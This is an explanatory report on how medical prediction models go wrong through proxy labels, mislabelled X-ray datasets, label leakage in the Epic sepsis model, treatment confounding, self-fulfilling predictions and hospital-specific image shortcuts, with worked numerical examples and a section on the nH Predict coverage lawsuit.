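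Data on past spending can make a medical model better at predicting cost but worse at measuring need. If Ann and Beth have identical diagnoses but Beth's bills were lower last year, adding those bills to a model that already has the diagnoses correctly lowers Beth's predicted cost, but it also moves her score further from her needs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on the dataset released by Obermeyer's team. To protect patients' privacy, this dataset contains artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 predictors, covering demographics, current health and past spending. The other used only the 128 that described current health. Both were then used to find patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of them at every programme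 size, and it selected more Black patients.

A developer who has to use cost as a proxy label can reduce the damage by withholding some inputs from the model, but it is hard to know which ones. Developers can calculate how an input relates to the proxy, but usually not how it relates to the true outcome, because they lack data on that outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, or testing a range of plausible assumptions about how the label arises. Both approaches require an understanding of how patients come to generate costs.

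### Labels taken from radiology reports

Labels can also be wrong when they are meant to name the disease itself. Training a model to read chest X-rays takes many thousands of images labeled with diagnoses, and paying radiologists to review them all again would be expensive. Researchers often use software to extract labels from the radiologists' original reports instead.

The US National Institutes of Health used this method for ChestXray14, a public research collection released in 2017 with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The software searched each report for keywords linked to 14 findings and for phrases that ruled them out. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images for each label and judged only whether the finding was visible. He applied a lenient rule, which counted anything that could plausibly be the finding,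 and a stricter one closer to clinical practice.

| Label in the dataset | Confirmed, lenient rule | Confirmed, stricter rule | Figure published with the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
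| Fibrosis (scarring) | 46% | 26% | None |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | None |
| No finding | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The emphysema label failed because the word has two meanings. Pulmonary emphysema is a lung disease, while subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin. The software did not distinguish them, and 86% of the images with the label showed air under the skin. A model trained on these images would learn to recognise the wrong condition.

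The pneumothorax label looks accurate in the table, but 80% of the confirmed cases had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. Many of those images showed no other sign of the condition, probably because the drain had worked. Among images without a drain, Oakden-Rayner confirmed the label in only 60%. The label was therefore least accurate for untreated patients, whom a detection tool most needs to find.

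Most of the remaining gap comes from what radiologists leave out of their reports, not from how the software reads them. The published figures measured how well the labels matched written reports in a different collection, and the match was good. But a radiologist writes a report to answer another doctor's question and does not list everything visible in the image. The radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last scan, or omit a finding that does not affect the patient's treatment. Better language software would extract the contents of reports more accurately but would still miss these omitted findings.

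Radiologists also use facts outside the image when they write their reports. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever is more likely to call a hazy patch pneumonia. ChestXray14 has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, although doctors can rarely tell them apart on an X-ray without clinical information. Oakden-Rayner found no pattern that explained why an image had one of these labels rather than another.

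His review has limits. He was the only radiologist who checked the images, and another would have disagreed with some of his judgements. The public files have far fewer shades of grey than the originals, and the heart often appeared as a solid white shape that hid anything behind it. He checked only whether labelled findings were present, so he couldn't estimate how often the labels missed findings. Still, most labels fell short of their published figures even though his lenient rule favoured the dataset.

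A second collection in the same review shows that asking radiologists directly reduces the problem but does not remove it. For MURA, a set of 40,561 X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders, radiologists at Stanford marked each study as normal or abnormal as they read it. They marked as abnormal 92% of the fractures that Oakden-Rayner found in his own reading, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team told him informally that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. A model trained on these labels would learn to overlook arthritis in the hand or wrist.

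These are faults in research data, and the review does not trace them into any product, but they still matter because researchers continue to use the collections. *VISION* (2024), an account of a national image-management project, describes ChestX-ray8, the earlier version of the same dataset, as still in frequent use. Later collections rely on reports too. Two language tools extracted the labels for the 377,110 images in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) from reports. *CheXpert* (2019), a set of 224,316 images from Stanford, keeps pneumonia as a label "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to represent images that suggested infection. Its developers at least told users what the label meant, and they added a category for uncertain findings.

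### A predicted length of stay as an alleged limit on care

A prediction can also cause problems when an organisation uses it to answer a question it was not built for. A lawsuit alleges this happened with nH Predict, a program that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to the government's own Medicare coverage for older Americans. It began using the services of naviHealth, the program's owner, in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020. A sample report in the court file used scores for mobility, activity and cognition to produce an expected length of stay, according to Medical Xpress (2023). According to the report's text, the patient's health plan had received it "for consideration in authorizing care".

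A length-of-stay estimate describes what happened to similar patients. Suppose ten people with the same scores stayed for 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 25 and 30 days. The average is about 17 days, which works well for planning beds, but an insurer that stopped paying after day 17 would cut off four of the ten early. Past stays also reflect what earlier insurers agreed to pay for, so they are an unreliable measure of what patients needed.

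Plan members and the estates of members who have died sued in November 2023 and amended their complaint in April 2024. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override the judgement of treating doctors and denied payment once care ran past the predicted date. According to Healthcare Finance News, they cite an investigation by the news outlet STAT suggesting that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction. One plaintiff, Carol Clemens, had a severe brain bleed. The plaintiffs say that her doctor ordered rehabilitation until 29 February 2024 but UnitedHealth covered it only until 15 February, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

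The complaint also alleges that the company knew the model had a "90% error rate", a phrase that has spread widely. The figure appears to be the share of appealed denials that, according to the complaint, federal administrative law judges reverse. It doesn't measure how far the predicted stays were from the real ones. The complaint puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. If the same share of denials went to appeal, reviewers would have overturned about two in every thousand and never examined the other 998. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrongful could be far below 90%. It could also be high, and the appeals alone can't show which.

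UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe nH Predict as a tool for planning discharge, such as arranging home care in time. They say the nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators may approve a stay but not refuse one, and refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians. The physicians, they say, apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the program. The company says its coordinators have not used nH Predict in pre-admission reviews since May 2023.

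In the same filing, the company acknowledges that coordinators use the prediction to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still medically necessary, although they have the final say on the schedule. So even by the company's account, the program can influence when a patient's coverage is reviewed. The dispute is over whether it also influences the decision to continue or end that coverage.

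No court has decided how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against the company because Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The court left the question of how UnitedHealth used the tool for later.

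In that order the court also cited an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is the strongest official evidence so far that denials changed, but we can't use it to separate the program's effect from that of the rest of naviHealth's review process, which began at the same time.

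The lawsuit may never show whether the predictions were accurate. The remaining claims concern what UnitedHealth promised, and the court ruled that the company need not produce the program's data, rules or source code. Outsiders therefore can't examine nH Predict the way Obermeyer and colleagues examined the cost program. The case was still open in August 2026, when the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

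### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The government has since brought AI into coverage reviews for traditional Medicare, which had required far fewer advance approvals than the private plans. In June 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It was scheduled to run for six years from January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI, together with clinical reviewers, to check whether selected treatments meet Medicare's existing coverage rules. These treatments include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

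CMS announced that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make any final decision that a request fails the rules. It excluded emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. It also said it would pay the companies a percentage of the savings from the care they avert, adjusted for quality. Critics, including members of Congress, object that this gives the companies a reason to refuse requests. Their objection is to the incentive and is not evidence that the software has wrongly refused anyone.

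Savings would be a poor measure of whether WISeR works, for the same reason that cost was a poor measure of illness. Spending falls by the same amount whether a reviewer stops a useless operation or one the patient needed. Appeals would catch only some of the mistakes, as in the nH Predict case. To estimate the rest, CMS could have independent doctors review a random sample of refused requests, including those nobody appealed, and publish how many met the coverage rules.

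## How does care already given mislead a prediction model?

Cost is a poor label for illness, but even a label as definite as death can mislead, because survival depends on treatment as well as illness. Medical records contain both, listing an infection alongside the antibiotics ordered for it and a patient's blood pressure alongside the drug that lowered it. A model trained on these records learns how patients fared under the care they received. Clinicians usually need to know something else, such as what will happen if they send a patient home, or who is falling ill before anyone has noticed.

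### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s an American research project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose many internal numbers are hard to interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The project nevertheless decided not to try the neural networks on patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

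The warning came from another method in the comparison, which produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about it. The doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana's account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

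In an invented example, a hospital sends 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where 50 die. Without intensive care, 200 would have died. The hospital gives ordinary care to 1,000 other patients, and 100 die.

| Group | Deaths in the records | Risk the model learns | Deaths without intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | 50 | 5% | 200 |
| 1,000 other patients | 100 | 10% | 100 |

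Suppose the hospital then admits everyone whose predicted risk is at least 8% and sends the others home. The patients with asthma go home, and 200 of them die instead of 50. Testing the model beforehand on patients kept out of training would not have revealed the problem, because the patients with asthma in that group also went to intensive care and about 5% of them died, as the model predicted. External validation at a second hospital with the same admission habits would not have revealed it either.

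Nobody was harmed in the real case, because the team found the asthma rule before its planned clinical trial. The team could also have corrected the neural networks for asthma, for instance by removing asthma as a feature or retraining without asthma patients. But it could not find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, a neural network might have rated pregnancy as protective, and there would have been no visible rule for anyone to question. The team went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but could be corrected by changing one visible weight.

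Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a newer kind of model that calculates a patient's risk by adding separate contributions from 46 features and ten pairs of features. Each contribution can be drawn as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, a standard method that is hard to interpret. The graph for asthma showed the old pattern, with a lower predicted risk for patients who had the condition.

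The paper describes two repairs: the developers can delete the asthma contribution, or an expert can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it is simpler but does not recover the true risk. In the invented hospital, a model with no other features would then give everybody the average risk of 7.5%, far below the 20% that patients with asthma would face without intensive care. The records don't contain the 20% figure because the hospital always gave these patients intensive care. Someone who knows the disease has to supply that figure, or at least the fact that asthma raises the risk.

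The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Patients whose doctors had not ordered a common blood test of kidney function had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors skip the test in people who look well. The model calculated these patterns correctly, but each one becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the predictions to decide who gets the care that produced them.

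### The Epic Sepsis Model

Treatment can also distort a prediction by revealing what the model is supposed to predict. The best-known example is a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning would be valuable. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that used patients' records to score each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic suggested setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

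Epic's own studies at three sites put the AUC of its sepsis model between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model raised an alert for 843 of them, or 33%, according to *Behind the mask* (Veritti, Rubinato and colleagues, 2023). Of its 6,971 alerts, 12% were correct, or about seven false alerts for every true one.

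Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement comes from how each side defined sepsis. A member of the Michigan team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, a definition the team considered imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point in a stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began, and a warning is useful only if it comes early enough.

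Results also vary widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between their results. A single figure, such as Epic's or Michigan's, is therefore a weak guide to how the model will perform at another hospital.

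### Scoring only the warnings that came in time

The 2021 study counted an alert as correct if it came before the patient met the definition of sepsis, but doctors often start treatment before then. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis and order blood tests at 3:00, then start antibiotics at 4:00. If the model issues an alert at 4:20 and the patient meets the definition at 6:00, the study's method would count the alert as a correct warning 100 minutes in advance, although the doctor suspected sepsis 80 minutes before the alert.

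Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late alerts. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They calculated accuracy from each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment, and did this for three different moments. The earliest was when clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (which tests for bacteria) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are under strain). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

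| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the last measure, the model did no better than guessing. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so a patient the model flagged before treatment was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient in the hospital.

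Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could reflect a doctor's decision instead of a change in the patient. Unlike a diagnosis added later, the order was already in the record when the model used it, but a warning is needed before the doctor acts, when the order does not yet exist. Some of the drop in AUC occurs because there is less data of every kind early in a stay. The researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without any orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Leakage probably accounts for part of the difference between the two drops, while the rest of the decline shows how hard it is for any model to recognise sepsis before a doctor does.

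Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The Michigan study did not measure outcomes, so it does not contradict this. An alert might still help by prompting a busy team to act on a suspicion it already has. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when hospitals used the model.

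### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different method, which combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it with its own past data. It is also trained on Sepsis-3, a definition doctors use that requires both signs of infection and failing organs. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

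In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model at four health systems just after it went into use. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 of the 227,091 patient visits. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
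| AUC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second row shows the important change. The new model's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers ignored everything after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In correctly flagged patients, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same comparison, so its best result was slightly above the range Epic had originally reported.

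The model still produces many false alerts, and a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a standard blood count is available, so the researchers left out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. The thresholds in the table differ so much that a hospital using another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

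Clinicians' decisions also affect the test through the label. Under Sepsis-3 as the study applied it, a patient has a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If the model detects sepsis that clinicians miss, its alert counts as false. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later make it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the second effect was small, although the old model was already raising alerts at all four sites. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, object similarly to the definition of sepsis in children, which also depends on a doctor ordering a test, and doctors order these tests too often.

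The Sepsis-3 onset time is also late by doctors' standards. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. Their answers came an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 time. A model could therefore alert a doctor several hours before the Sepsis-3 time and still be too late to change when treatment starts. For this reason, the second row of the table is a better test than the first, but neither shows that fewer patients died, which the 2026 study did not examine.

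### Drugs and tests that contain the answer

In the sepsis case the leak was a matter of hours, but other models have used treatments that probably began long after the disease did. In 2018 Ye and colleagues built a research model to predict which people in one US state's health records would develop high blood pressure in the following year. It achieved an AUC of 0.870 on data from a later year. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, examined its most important features. Five of the top six were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure.

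Many of these people probably already had high blood pressure that a doctor had treated without recording the diagnosis. The model would then be identifying unrecorded cases rather than predicting new ones. A doctor could suspect high blood pressure from a losartan prescription without the model. Some of the drugs also treat other illnesses, such as heart failure, so a few of the patients may not have had high blood pressure when the year began. The letter does not estimate how much the AUC depended on the drugs, but it asks Ye's team to recalculate it without them.

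Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients with COVID-19 would go to intensive care, with and without data on whether the patient had been on a ventilator. Ventilation usually begins after admission to intensive care, so most patients who had been ventilated had already been admitted. Removing the ventilator data lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the share of flagged patients who went to intensive care from about half to 17%.

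Leakage can be harder to spot than a drug name. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a review of AI models for kidney disease, found that many studies predicted the disease from the same laboratory values that doctors use to define it. Such a model can identify patients who already have the disease, but its high AUC doesn't show whether it could have warned them earlier. Sokol and colleagues describe a similar error in timing. Researchers often treat a test result as available when the nurse takes the blood, but in a hospital it arrives only after the laboratory reports it.

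No statistical test reliably detects inputs that reflect care already given, according to Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues. Testing the model on patients kept out of training doesn't help, because the same drugs appear in their records. The developer has to work out when each input enters the record and whether it is there because of the disease itself or because a doctor suspected it. An implausibly high AUC or treatments at the top of the feature list are good reasons to check.

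### When a test says more than its result

Even an ordinary blood test provides information beyond its result, because somebody thought the test worth doing at that hour. Hospitals collect many routine samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. If a patient's blood is drawn at three in the morning, a nurse or doctor was probably worried. If two patients have identical white-cell counts, the one tested in the middle of the night is likely to be in more danger than the one tested during routine collection.

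Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over a year in 2005 and 2006. They compared how well each test's result and the circumstances of its order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests (86%), the fact that a doctor had ordered the test was itself associated with survival. In 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare the two directly, the timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did.

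The amount of data in a record can also mislead a model, because sicker patients tend to have more of it. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in severe ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many days with drug orders. Researchers who clean a dataset by keeping only patients with plenty of data, a common practice, therefore end up with a sicker population than the one their model will be used on.

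Unlike information about the blood-pressure drugs, the timing of tests is available when the model makes its prediction. Using it is legitimate and improves the forecast if the aim is only to predict deaths at the same hospital. It is a problem when the model is supposed to tell doctors something new, because a score that rises when a doctor orders a test at night reflects a worry the doctor already has. The model's predictions can also become misleading when ordering habits change. For example, a hospital that ordered lactate tests only for patients who looked ill might begin ordering them for everyone with a fever. A model that treats the order as a danger sign will then raise its scores across the ward, although the patients are no sicker than before.

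Some developers now measure the effect. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists tests ordered because clinicians suspected a problem among the biases in its data. The researchers ran separate analyses to estimate how much the pattern of measurements, rather than their values, contributed to the model's predictions.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

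Care already given affects what a model learns. Once a hospital uses the model to decide who gets treatment, its predictions also affect patients' care and the outcomes in later records. In the asthma example, those records would eventually have exposed the mistake, because 200 people would have died where the model predicted 50. The situation is worse when the harm makes the model look more accurate.

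Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical case from cancer care. A centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to stop treating those who would benefit too little to justify the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

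Suppose that 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group but doubles it in the second.

| Group | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Model's prediction | Alive at six months, only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 slow tumours | 300 | 60% | 300 |
| 500 fast tumours | 200 | 40% | 100 |

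The new policy causes 100 additional deaths within six months. But it also widens the gap between the groups, so the model separates survivors from the dead more clearly, and its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model was improving.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this result holds more generally in a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the centre reserves it for patients with the better outlook, the AUC always stays level or rises. The same rise can accompany harm or benefit, because some patients lose a treatment that worked if the centre used to treat everyone, but some gain one if it used to treat no one. A model's accuracy on past records, including those from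 other hospitals, doesn't show whether using it will help or harm patients either.

When doctors give an effective treatment to patients at high risk, as they do with cholesterol-lowering drugs, the treatment makes the model look less accurate. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of a heart attack for each of 100 people, and the drug prevents a quarter of the attacks they would have had. Fifteen people have an attack instead of 20, so the model appears to overstate risk, even though using it helped prevent five attacks.

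A calibration check would catch the error in the radiotherapy case at first, since the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 20% did. But hospitals often respond to such a gap by updating the model with recent data. The updated model would correctly predict 20%, and the centre would have an even stronger reason not to treat these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital begins using it to choose treatments, it has been useless for that purpose. If the same predictions match the outcomes in both periods, the patients' outcomes have not changed.

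Doctors use some prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, partly to avoid giving harsh treatment to patients who are unlikely to benefit. That is reasonable if the treatment would not help them, but a prediction of early death doesn't establish this, because a patient with a bad outlook may still gain more from treatment than one with a good outlook. To find out who benefits, researchers have to estimate how the same kind of patient would do with and without the treatment, ideally from a randomised trial.

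When a hospital uses a model's predictions to decide who gets a treatment, it may stop collecting the data needed to correct those predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for people with failing lungs after a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer receive ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's data will not show it, because none of them will have received it.

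## Why do diagnostic models learn something other than the disease?

Medical care leaves traces in images as well as in written records. A chest X-ray may show a tube that a doctor inserted, a metal letter that a technician placed beside the patient, or shades of grey peculiar to one brand of machine. A model can use any of these as a shortcut, and such a shortcut is harder to notice than one in a written record. A developer who sees blood-pressure drugs at the top of a feature list may suspect a shortcut, but an image model's inputs are thousands of unnamed pixels.

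### How a model learns a shortcut

Suppose two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a pneumonia detector. Hospital A admits very sick people, and 300 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Hospital B mostly does routine check-ups, and 10 of its 1,000 patients have it. Technicians at A put a metal "L" in the top corner of each X-ray, while those at B use a smaller letter lower down.

Pneumonia appears as a hazy patch that varies in size, position and density, but each hospital's letter looks the same in all its pictures. Training keeps adjustments that bring the model's predictions closer to the labels. Because almost all the pneumonia is at hospital A, raising the score of every picture with A's letter improves the predictions immediately. A model can learn this rule long before it can recognise a hazy patch.

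Suppose the model learns nothing else, and gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low one. Pairing each of the 310 patients who have pneumonia with each of the 1,690 who don't gives 523,900 pairs, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without pneumonia | Pairs | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | At B | 297,000 | Correct |
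| At either hospital | At the same hospital | 219,900 | Tie |
| At B | At A | 7,000 | Wrong |

The correct pairs plus half the ties make 406,950 out of 523,900, an AUC of about 0.78. The model can't recognise pneumonia at all.

Testing the model on patients kept out of training would not reveal this, because they come from the same two hospitals, with the same letters and the same rates of pneumonia. The AUC would again be about 0.78. The developers would find the fault if they calculated the AUC separately for each hospital, where all the scores are tied and the AUC is 0.5. They could also test the model at a third hospital that uses neither letter.

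Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) point out in *No Fair Lunch* that even a model with no errors on its training data would reproduce a bias in those data. To judge whether a model should use a link between some feature and a disease, they suggest asking whether the link would still hold in an unbiased setting where doctors might use the model. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that reads brain scans should use it. A letter in the corner of an image that identifies the hospital predicts pneumonia only as long as that hospital has the sicker patients. Jones and colleagues argue that the data alone can't separate the two kinds of link, so somebody has to know how each one arose.

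### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that real models behave much like the invented one. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The images labeled positive for pneumonia made up 34.2% of the Mount Sinai set, 1.2% of the NIH set and 1.0% of the Indiana set.

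The researchers trained one model on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at these two sites for testing, and used the Indiana images only as an external test.

| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both sites pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
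| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sites scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but within either hospital it was about as good as the model trained there alone. Most of the apparent gain came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by their hospital's average rate of pneumonia scored 0.861 on the same test.

Combining the data did not visibly reduce performance at Indiana, where the joint model had the highest AUC of the three models. But its pooled test result was a poor predictor of its performance there. With a threshold set to detect 95% of pneumonia cases, the model correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test but only 23% at Indiana.

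To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two main hospitals. Every group had a pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both sites | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
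| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more the two rates differed, the better the model appeared to perform on patients from the hospitals in its training data. The internal and external results matched only when the rates were equal.

A separate model trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, describes some of the clues, including the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 of the squares on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in machines,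 image processing or file compression probably affect the whole image. The researchers also shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, a common step, and they suspect that losing fine detail makes a model depend more on such clues.

Using a model only in the hospital where it was trained would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a model distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers, some of them from medicine and radiology departments, noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

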